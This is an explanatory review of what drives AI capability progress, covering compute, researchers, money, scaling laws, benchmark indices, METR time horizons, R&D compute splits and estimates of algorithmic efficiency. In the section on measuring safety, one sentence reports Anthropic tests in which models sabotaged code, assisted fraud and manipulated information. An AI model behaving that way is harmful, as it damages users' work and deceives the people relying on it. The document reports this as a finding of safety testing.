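# What drives progress in AI capabilities and AI safety research

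## The inputs, the outcomes and the paths between them

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) means growth in what AI systems can do from one generation to the next. People who study its causes usually name three inputs: computing power, researchers and money. They disagree about how much each contributes and how. For example, more computing power lets a developer train a larger model, but it also lets the developer's staff test more ideas, and a good idea improves models of every size. Forecasts of AI progress, and of how a limit on chip sales would affect it, depend on the size of these effects.

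The same inputs go into safety research, which is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. It includes alignment (making a system pursue what its developers intend), interpretability (finding out how a system arrives at its outputs) and safety testing.

Compute is the computing power used in AI work. Analysts measure it either in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips and the hours they run. Training compute is used for the run that produces a released model. Experimental compute is used for trial runs that test ideas. Inference compute is used to run finished models, for customers or for the developer's own research.

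### From money to capability

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) represents AI development as a graph, with an arrow to each variable from everything that helps produce it. The table below lists the main arrows in simplified form. It adds one from money to researchers, whose number the paper takes as given.

| From | To | What happens |
|---|---|---|
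| Money | Chips, researchers, data | Developers rent or buy chips, pay salaries and pay for data |
| Researchers and experimental compute | Better algorithms and data | Staff test ideas in trial runs and keep the ones that work |
| Better algorithms and data | Capability | A training run of a given size yields a more capable model |
| Training compute | Capability | A larger run yields a more capable model |
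| Capability | Money | Customers pay for the models and investors fund the next ones |
| Capability | Better algorithms | Models do part of the research work |

Algorithmic efficiency is the usual measure of "better algorithms". It is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, so a method that reaches last year's level with a third of the compute triples algorithmic efficiency. As usually measured, it also includes gains from better data. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026, the training compute needed to match its accuracy in predicting text had fallen by a factor of 700, or about 2.5 times a year. Training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute, which measures the scale of a training run by combining the compute used with the improvement in methods.

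The two routes from compute to capability differ in their timing. Extra training compute improves the next model. Researchers and experiments determine how fast efficiency improves, and these improvements accumulate, so a method found this year can be used in every model trained afterwards.

Money improves AI capabilities only through what it buys. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in 2025 operating expenses on compute and infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. Capability also brings in money. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts the company's revenue at $41 million in 2023 and $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that investors expecting future earnings, rather than customers, have financed most of what AI laboratories spend.

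In the same graph, safety research needs compute for experiments, capable models to study, and researchers, many of whom could do capability work instead. Anthropic's share prospectus describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If that description includes safety work, a chip-hour used for a safety experiment is unavailable for a training run or a paying customer.

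### Adding up the effects

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in an input, with other inputs held fixed. The elasticity of Y with respect to X is ∂log Y / ∂log X, and if Y = Xᵃ, it is the exponent a. With an elasticity of 0.5, a developer has to quadruple the input to double the output.

An intermediate variable, or mediator, is something that an input changes and that in turn changes the outcome. For example, more compute allows more experiments, which raise algorithmic efficiency, which raises capability. The total effect of compute on capability is the whole change in capability that results from more compute. The indirect effect is the part that passes through algorithmic efficiency, and the direct effect is the rest. Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which intermediate variables are specified. If they are chips, staff and data,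 money has no direct effect on capability, because its whole effect passes through them.

Suppose a developer increases all its compute, for training and for experiments alike, by one percent. Suppose too that capability has an elasticity of 1 to training compute and 1 to algorithmic efficiency, and that algorithmic efficiency has an elasticity of 0.5 to compute. The larger training run raises capability by 1 percent. The extra experiments raise efficiency by 0.5 percent, and this raises capability by a further 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 percent. The total effect is therefore

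1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5.

Throughout their model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate an input's total effect by multiplying the elasticities along each path and adding the results across paths. For larger changes, the effects of the paths multiply, so a developer that doubled all its compute would multiply capability by 2 through the larger run and by about 1.41 through better algorithms, or by about 2.83 altogether.

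The 0.5 is an illustration, not an estimate, but the example shows why it matters which effect someone means. A rule that capped the size of final training runs but left experiments alone would act only through the direct effect. A shortage of chips would act through both, so an official who counted only the direct effect would understate the loss by a third. An analyst can make the same mistake by comparing only models of equal algorithmic efficiency, which removes the indirect effect. Leaving efficiency out of the analysis is not enough to fix this, because developers decide how much to experiment based on what they already know.

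### Measuring capability and safety

Estimating an elasticity requires a numerical measure of output. For capability, this measure is usually built from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. A single benchmark is poorly suited to long comparisons because early models score close to zero on a hard one, and the best models may score close to full marks within a year or two of its release.

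Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out a way to join many benchmarks into one scale. They give each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D, and suppose that

score(m, b) = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100 percent and α says how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because benchmarks overlap in the models that have taken them, two models can end up on the same scale without ever having sat the same test. Neither dates nor training compute enter the calculation, which matters here: a measure with compute built into it would be no use for finding out what compute does.

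Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI and its inputs, publishes a rescaled and regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, first appeared in September 2024. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since then, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* figures, updated in November 2026. Models without that feature improved by 6 points a year.

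The time horizon, developed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has a more tangible unit. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate, often 50 percent. It agrees fairly well with the capability score from Ho and colleagues. They fitted a line from their score to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60 percent of the models that had both measures and keeping the rest for checking, and report an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. On that line, one year's gain in score by the leading models in their data corresponds to multiplying the time horizon by about 7.6.

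So adding a fixed number of points to the index goes with multiplying the time horizon by a fixed factor. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues convert the index to an exponential, e to the power of ECI, before they calculate an elasticity. From Epoch's data, they estimate that the elasticity of capability to training compute is about 6.5, which means that doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points. The worked example used an elasticity of 1 because it in effect measured capability in units of effective compute, which makes both elasticities 1 by definition. If both were 6.5 instead, the total effect would be 9.75, which is still 1.5 times the direct effect. Elasticities involving capability can be compared across studies only after checking their units.

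All of this depends on treating capability as one number, which Ho and colleagues say it is not. They keep the assumption because it is simple and predicts most scores tolerably well. The errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. Cunningham and colleagues raise a more serious version of the problem. They separate the narrow capabilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter to the economy, and show that progress in the narrow ones could speed up without faster progress in the broad ones, a difference that a single index would obscure.

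Safety research has no counterpart to the ECI or the time horizon, for reasons more fundamental than a lack of effort. Capability benchmarks have right answers, and models that do well on one tend to do well on others, so a single scale can summarize much of their performance. The products of safety research are harder to compare. There is no obvious way to weigh a technique for reading a model's internal states against a test that catches deception. Safety research ultimately aims to prevent harm, and prevented harm is hard to measure, especially since much of the concern is with events that are rare or have not yet occurred. What counts as adequate safety also changes, because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves, and a method that was adequate for one generation may fall short for the next.

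Even a count of problems is hard to interpret. Reuters describes Anthropic research in which models sabotaged code, assisted fraud and manipulated information in controlled tests. A longer list of such findings could come from worse models or from better tests. Analysts can count safety researchers, papers, or results on a particular test, but these are either inputs or narrow outputs. For safety research, analysts can therefore put numbers on very few of the graph's arrows.

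### How fast the inputs have grown

Measures of the inputs are better. Most come from Epoch AI, which counts chips in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. It calculates the world total from chip sales, as *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains. For individual developers that have disclosed their electrical power, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts that figure into a number of chips.

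| Input | Growth per year | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5× | Since 2020 | Epoch AI |
| Cost of training runs | 3.5× | Recent trend | Epoch AI |
| World stock of AI chips, by computing power | About 3× | 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | Since 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Compute available to OpenAI | About 4× | 2024 and 2025 | Epoch AI |
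| Total staff of leading laboratories | 2–3× | 2023–2025 | Cunningham and colleagues |

Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6 times a year for the training-compute figure. This is consistent with the cost figure of 3.5, because performance per dollar of AI chips has improved by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, and 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2. On these numbers, higher spending accounts for most of the growth and cheaper computation for the rest. The trend is less certain for the latest models because, according to Cunningham and colleagues, data on training compute since 2024 are scarce.

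By the end of 2025, sellers had delivered AI chips equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s. About 16 million of these were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. Growth in new sales has slowed from roughly sixfold a year in 2023, and growth in the total stock is slowing too. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the latest yearly growth in computing capacity at 2.6 times. There are signs that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI finds them statistically insignificant and says they may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

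OpenAI's compute has grown faster than the world total, from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Its share of the world's chips therefore rose, but at the end of 2025 it still used only about 10 to 15 percent of those in operation. Google DeepMind was probably close behind OpenAI with 1.6 million, and Anthropic had about 1.2 million. Each of these end-of-2025 figures is uncertain by several hundred thousand.

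Staff numbers are the weakest of the series because they cover everyone on the payroll, including people in sales and administration. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish a breakdown by role and seniority. The table does show that every input rose steeply over the same few years, so a chart of capability against any one of them will show a close fit, regardless of which inputs caused the progress.

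### How developers divide their R&D compute

The worked example had separate paths for training and for experiments, so it matters how much compute each one uses. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. Press reports, based on documents OpenAI had shown investors, gave $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute, which was one instalment of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI guessed that "several" meant two, which makes $2 billion for research. It then added the $3 billion for training to get $5 billion for research and development (R&D), because nobody outside OpenAI knows where the company draws the line between training and research.

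It then estimated the cost of the final training runs for models released from about the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it multiplied the probable number of chips (40,000 to 100,000) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and an hourly price of $1.50 to $3. It put the final runs at about $500 million altogether, a tenth of the R&D total. Both figures are uncertain, because the training estimate relies on ranges like these and the R&D total comes from investor documents dated September 2024, which contained projections for the last quarter.

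*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) adds two more cases, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Both companies published their R&D compute spending in the accounts for their stock-market listings. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs by dividing the number of operations used to train each released model by the speed the chips would realistically have reached, then multiplying by an hourly price.

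| Company | Spending period | R&D compute spending | Share on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The finding that final runs take a minority of the money looks solid, because it holds for companies of very different sizes and locations. The differences between the companies are less certain. Denain and Wu had expected developers behind the frontier to spend relatively less on exploration, since they can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai does not. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share of MiniMax's spending that went to final runs drops to about 12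 percent.

Besides experiments in the strict sense, the remaining 77 to 90 percent includes generating synthetic training data and training models that the company never released. These percentages are also shares of spending, not of operations performed. Chips sit idle more often during experimental work because of failed jobs and waits between runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

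Splits like these are some evidence of what developers believe about returns. Cunningham and colleagues use the standard economic result that if a firm minimises its costs, and doubling every input would double the output, each input's share of spending equals its elasticity. Even if the firm doesn't manage to minimise its costs, the shares still reflect its own judgement of what each input is worth. A developer who believed the elasticities in the worked example, and cared only about its next model, would put two thirds of its compute into the final run, in line with the ratio of 1 to 0.5. OpenAI put in about a tenth. Experimental results carry over to later models and some of the spending had other purposes, so this split doesn't establish that experiments have an elasticity far above 0.5. But the company evidently did not regard the final run as the main use of its compute.

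Final training runs can shrink while R&D compute grows. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but probably more in total when experiments are included, since OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use accounted for at least 66 percent of Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, but gives no figure for final runs alone.

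These estimates include no comparable figure for safety research. Both Epoch AI and Denain and Wu sort spending by stage of development, so safety and capability experiments fall in the same category. Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers.

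## The case that computing power drives most progress

More computing power improves AI systems by allowing larger training runs and more experiments. According to one long-standing view, these effects are large enough that growth in computing power determines how fast the whole field progresses. People who hold this view still think researchers matter, but they believe that ideas mostly become useful once computers are fast enough.

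### Hardware as the pacing factor

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that AI programs improve at the rate at which researchers get faster computers. Between 1960 and 1990 the power of computers in general grew a hundred thousandfold, but the machines AI researchers used stayed at about one million instructions per second (1 MIPS), because research groups were growing in number and had little money for computers. In Moravec's account, the field made little progress during those thirty years. After 1990 the power available to a single AI program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs for reading text, recognising speech and steering vehicles began to work.

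Chess provides a rough comparison, because computer manufacturers lent chess programmers their best machines throughout this period. Chess programs improved steadily from the 1950s until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Moravec credits the improvement to a few good ideas and especially to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore.

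Many of Moravec's colleagues believed the opposite. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, wrote that existing computers were powerful enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) questioned Moravec's choice of examples. Progress had tracked hardware in chess, image analysis and speech recognition, he argued, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed to need so much processing power. These researchers chose problems where the obstacle seemed to be a program's lack of knowledge and faster computers might not help. Moravec replied that they had misjudged their problems, because most human intelligence is unconscious and requires vast computation as well as vast knowledge.

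Hanson also asked whether, by Moravec's logic, a funder should dismiss most researchers and give the rest supercomputers. Moravec answered with an example in which a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year and the price of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have hardware fast enough for human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers with a $10 million machine each would have it in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then. He ended up claiming only that computing power set the pace of progress under the circumstances of the time. Hanson replied that a complete model needed a production function, an equation that gives the rate of successful trials for a given computer speed and number of researchers.

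In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) argued that general methods able to use ever more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge of a subject. During a typical project, researchers treat the available compute as fixed, so adding expert knowledge looks like the best way to improve a program. Over a slightly longer period, compute grows enormously, and programs based on search (examining many possible solutions) or learning overtake the hand-built ones. Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

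Sutton's argument is about which algorithms last. Algorithms could still matter a lot under it, since search and learning are also ideas that people had to develop. Sutton also chose his cases with hindsight and did not quantify the effect of computing power.

### Scaling laws

Scaling laws put numbers on part of this view. They are equations that relate a model's performance to the size of its training run. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this equation to the results:

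L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

| Symbol | Meaning | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| L | Loss, the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text (lower is better) | – |
| N | Number of parameters, the adjustable values that make up the model | – |
| D | Number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text | – |
| E | The loss that would remain even for an ideal model, because text is partly unpredictable | 1.82 |
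| A and α | The extra loss from a model of limited size, and how fast it shrinks as N grows | 482 and 0.348 |
| B and β | The extra loss from limited training text, and how fast it shrinks as D grows | 2,085 and 0.366 |

The fitted values come from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which reconstructed the data from a chart in the original paper and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. The original values implied that developers should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, but the corrected ones imply about 20.

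Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a developer can use the same compute to train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more text. Gopher, an earlier model, had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected values, the equation puts Gopher's loss 0.182 above the minimum E and Chinchilla's 0.157 above it. Nearly three quarters of Gopher's excess comes from too little text. Doubling both Chinchilla's size and its text would quadruple the compute and reduce its excess to 0.122, a cut of 22 percent. Each further quadrupling would cut the remaining excess by about the same percentage, so the loss would keep falling, but by smaller amounts.

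The Chinchilla experiments give causal evidence because Hoffmann and colleagues chose the number of parameters and training tokens for each run and kept the rest of the method essentially the same. Better algorithms therefore cannot explain why a larger run achieved a lower loss, a point Whitfill (2025) makes in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. The effect of computing power is harder to isolate among released models, because a developer with better methods may also choose a larger or smaller run.

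The evidence covers only the direct effect of training compute on loss, though. Ho and colleagues found evidence of a similar relationship with capability. Within families of models that share algorithms and data, capability scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports another limit. The Chinchilla equation fits its original data well, but its predictions become less accurate the more a training run exceeds the size of those used to fit it. Developers also don't always aim for the lowest loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that twenty tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. Many developers now train small models on far more text because small models are cheaper to run.

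Chinchilla also supports the other side, because its gain over Gopher came from a better understanding of how to use compute. It scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, more than 7 points above Gopher on the same compute budget. Earlier guidance from Kaplan and colleagues had led developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models.

### Compute and the scores of released models

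To find out how much compute has contributed in practice, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and left out reasoning models because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering. They then fitted a regression, which in simplified form is

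log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder.

The log-odds of a score y is ln(y/(1 − y)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent, where scores can barely move. A coefficient of 0.79 means that ten times the compute would raise a score of 50 percent to about 69 percent. The period effect represents progress shared across the field, and has one value for each of three release periods. From the first period to the last, this progress raised scores as much as a 7.5-fold increase in compute would. The developer effect represents a company's lasting advantage over others, the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder is specific to each model.

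Mertens and colleagues then estimated how much of the variation in scores each factor accounts for. The factors overlap, so the order in which they are added to the regression matters. If later models also tend to use more compute, for example, the share attributed to compute depends on whether it is added before or after the release date. A Shapley decomposition adds the factors in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit. Across all 809 models, compute accounts for 32 percent of the variation, developer effects for 14 percent and shared progress for about 7 percent. The remaining 47 percent is specific to individual models. Among the 122 models from ten major developers, compute's share rises to 45 percent.

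The paper's best-known result, that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance differences at the frontier, comes from a separate calculation. Mertens and colleagues took the best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last, GPT-4.5, and split their fitted scores into the parts of the regression. Compute made up 77 percent for Llama 2 70B and 88 percent for GPT-4.5. They also split the increase from one to the other, from a score of 30.2 percent to 84.6 percent:

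| Component | Contribution to the increase in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer effect | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total (after rounding) | +2.5 |

On these figures, compute alone accounts for more than the whole increase, and GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute, date and developer would predict.

The figure of 2.9 for compute's contribution is probably too high. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so Mertens and colleagues use an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, which they call highly uncertain. Epoch AI's highest estimates for the same run are 100,000 chips and 165 days. If the chips were H100s, which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format usual for training, running them at full speed throughout would give only 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations. Using that total lowers compute's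 contribution to about 2.6. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without models whose compute figures came from the same source as GPT-4.5's. DeepSeek V3 then replaced GPT-4.5 as the best late model, and compute contributed 1.5, compared with 0.7 for shared progress.

A bigger concern is that the calculation applies one coefficient, 0.79, to models of every size. Mertens and colleagues got a coefficient of 0.47 when they ran the regression only on the larger half of the major developers' models. With that coefficient, the 5,000-fold growth in compute between the two models adds about 1.7, or roughly 70 percent of the increase. Compute remains the largest contributor at the frontier under each of these alternatives, but its lead over everything else is smaller than in the headline estimate.

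Below the frontier, methods matter more. The compute that major developers needed for a score of 15 percent fell 50-fold over the period. Efficiency also varies widely within companies. After adjusting for compute, release period and developer, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. This figure pools the models of all ten major developers, so it describes the typical spread within a firm. Specialisation, fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) and errors in the compute data all contribute to it. On a mathematics test, where some developers may have made a special effort, the gap was 186-fold.

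These percentages depend on how much compute varied or grew, so they don't measure the effect of adding compute. If every developer had used the same amount, compute would account for none of the variation in scores, even though a tenfold increase would help exactly as much as before. Compute's share at the frontier is high partly because compute grew 5,000-fold there, while shared progress was equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. If compute grew more slowly, its share would fall even if an extra chip helped just as much.

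The coefficient on compute comes closer to measuring a causal effect, but it has the same problem as other comparisons of released models, because developers chose the size of their training runs. It also leaves out compute's indirect effect through shared progress and developer advantages, which the regression holds fixed. Even the direct effect is hard to separate from the effect of better algorithms if, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues, many algorithmic gains appear only at large scale.

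### What slower growth in compute would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, include the route through better algorithms as well. Their model has two equations:

H = F(Q × T)

dQ/dt ∝ Q^(1−b) × X^λ

H is the time horizon, Q is algorithmic efficiency, T is training compute and X is experimental compute. The first equation makes the time horizon depend on effective compute. The second, which has no term for researchers, gives the speed at which efficiency improves. In it, λ is the extra speed from more experimental compute, and b measures how much harder further improvements become as efficiency rises.

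If experimental compute grows steadily, the growth rate of efficiency settles at λ/b times the growth rate of experimental compute. The time horizon's growth rate is its elasticity to effective compute, γ, multiplied by the growth of training compute and efficiency added together. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate g, then

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/b) × g.

Halving g therefore halves the growth of the time horizon, as long as γ stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ has been constant because compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. They estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/b. Together these give a total elasticity of about 0.89, slightly more than half of which comes directly from larger training runs.

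The least realistic assumption is that researchers make no difference. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues instead assume that staff contribute about two thirds of the research input and that their number keeps growing at OpenAI's rate of 1.6 times a year. Halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. The change is small because the direct effect of compute does not depend on researchers. The model also assumes that AI systems cannot speed up algorithmic progress by doing research unless they have more chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is contestable and that their forecast would fail if it were false.

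Past trends alone cannot confirm the model, because staff and spending rose over the same years. Whitfill and colleagues therefore used two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to test whether γ is constant. Models within each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. The researchers measured time horizons directly for the Llama models, though less carefully than METR usually does, and also estimated horizons from benchmark scores. If γ is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in both families. One shared slope accounted for 91 percent of the variation within the groups of data points.

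The largest models fell somewhat below the line. The Llama models all used the same training text, so the bigger ones had too little text for their size. Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla equation to calculate how much compute would have reached the same loss with the best ratio of text to parameters, and the fit rose to 95 percent. A curve that flattens at higher compute fit even better, at 97 percent. They call the evidence broadly consistent with the theory but not decisive, because it comes from only two model families. The test also examines only the effect of training compute, so it provides no evidence on the second equation, which describes how experiments lead to better algorithms.

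The forecast is based on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, as reported by *The Information*, with growth assumed to continue at the final year's rate after that. On this path, compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the past trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
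| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, if returns to compute diminish | 7 years |

Later milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins. The tasks models can complete at 80 percent reliability are shorter than those they can complete at 50 percent, so the 80 percent milestones come later and are delayed more. The forecast is also sensitive to the shape of the curve. In the last row, the flatter curve that best fit the Llama and Qwen data more than triples the delay for one-week tasks.

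### The forecast and the record of 2026

Events in 2026 cannot confirm or refute the forecast, because OpenAI's projected compute follows the old trend until about 2028, and until then the model predicts the same path as a simple extrapolation. The data show little sign of a slowdown in capability growth. Epoch AI's index rose by an average of 14 points a year in figures that run into late 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that a METR staff member made forecasts for software engineering on January 14, 2026 and found them much too conservative about a month later. Epoch AI's figure for compute growth, 2.6 times a year, covers all users of AI chips, whereas the model's input is the R&D compute of a leading developer.

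The growth in time horizons in 2024 and 2025 is already hard to reconcile with the rule of proportional growth. The time horizon doubled about every three and a half months in those years, compared with about every seven months over the longer run. Under Whitfill and colleagues' model, compute would have had to grow at twice its previous rate to produce this change, but *METR time horizons now 10x year* points out that the cost of compute did not grow any faster.

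The post considers one way to reconcile the two, in which a new use of reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful answers) produced a temporary burst. Growth would then slow during 2026 and return to the seven-month doubling in 2027. Two years of the faster rate would still leave the time horizon about ten times longer than the old trend implied. In that case, compute would have set the long-run rate, and a change of method would have added the tenfold gain.

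Changes in measurement are too small to explain the acceleration. In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its statistical method, which lowered recent estimates by up to 20 percent, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). That is about one month of growth at the faster rate. It will be harder to tell whether the faster growth has ended, because most of the tasks behind METR's original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The best models now complete so many of these tasks that the results are of little use for judging performance on longer work.

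## The case that researchers, methods and data matter as much

Two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in capability. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as the company's 2020 model GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates from this case that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of 2 to 5 each year. People who stress the role of researchers argue that ideas contribute independently of scale, because more chips alone would not have turned GPT-3's methods and training text into those of a 2025 model.

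In other areas of computing, researchers have separated the effects of methods and hardware by experiment. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) tested programs that solve SAT problems, which ask whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Programs from 2019 running on computers from around 1999 solved about as many problems as programs from the early 2000s running on computers from 2019, so two decades of better methods were worth about as much as two decades of better hardware. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes this experiment and some from machine learning. Hernandez and Brown (2020) rebuilt image classifiers and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the best one of 2012, had fallen 44-fold. Karpathy (2022) retrained a 1989 program for reading handwritten digits with modern techniques and cut its error rate by 60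 percent without making the model larger.

Faster hardware cannot explain these gains, because the experimenters either kept the hardware the same or measured the compute used. But the experiments compare methods that researchers had already found, and someone who shares Moravec's view could reply that researchers needed faster machines to find those methods.

### Progress that compute does not explain

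Retraining large language models with old and new methods would be expensive, so most estimates of algorithmic progress compare models that developers have already released. An analyst collects each model's performance, training compute and release date, works out how much performance rises with compute, and counts the rest of the improvement as algorithmic progress. Economists measure productivity growth in a similar way, as the growth in output that labour and capital do not explain. A remainder of this kind includes everything the analyst failed to record, such as better data, as well as errors in the compute figures.

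Ho and colleagues assembled usable data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Their measure of performance was loss on three standard collections of text. They took the Chinchilla equation and replaced the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D with effective quantities that also grow with time:

L = A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

N_eff = N × e^(nt) and D_eff = D × e^(dt)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and n and d are the rates at which better methods reduce the need for parameters and data. The equation omits the minimum loss E, which could not be determined precisely from the data. Since training compute is proportional to N × D, algorithmic efficiency grows at the rate n + d. For example, if better methods doubled effective data every 12 months and effective parameters every 24 months, efficiency would double every 8 months.

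Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation and checked how well each one predicted models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, which is a drop by a factor of about 2.7 a year. The transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models since 2018, reduced the compute needed roughly sevenfold, equal to almost two years of progress at the average rate.

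From 2014 to 2023, progress at about this rate would have improved performance as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Actual training compute grew about a millionfold, so methods supplied a little over 40 percent of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues also used a Shapley decomposition, the averaging technique that Mertens and colleagues later applied to benchmark scores. It attributes 5 to 40 percent of the improvement in text prediction to algorithms and the rest to scale. Ho and colleagues warn that the 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation, because they never observed a saving anywhere near that large in their data.

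### Why later estimates are higher

Most later estimates are higher. One, by Scher (2025), tracks how quickly training compute falls among models that reach a fixed level of capability. This measures how fast developers can catch up with a level someone else has already reached. Another is a best guess by Anson Ho, lead author of the 2024 paper, in a 2026 post for Epoch AI's newsletter, which publishes its authors' personal views. The table gives the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year, mostly as listed in Ho's post.

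| Estimate | Growth per year | Range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5–64× | Scaling equation fitted to text-prediction loss |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3× | 2–40× | Statistical model |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 1–50× | Capability scores, with the effect of compute taken from Llama models |
| Scher, 2025 | 16× (best guess 20×) | 2–200× | Falling compute at a fixed capability |
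| Ho, 2026 | 10× | 2–50× | Judgement, including post-training |

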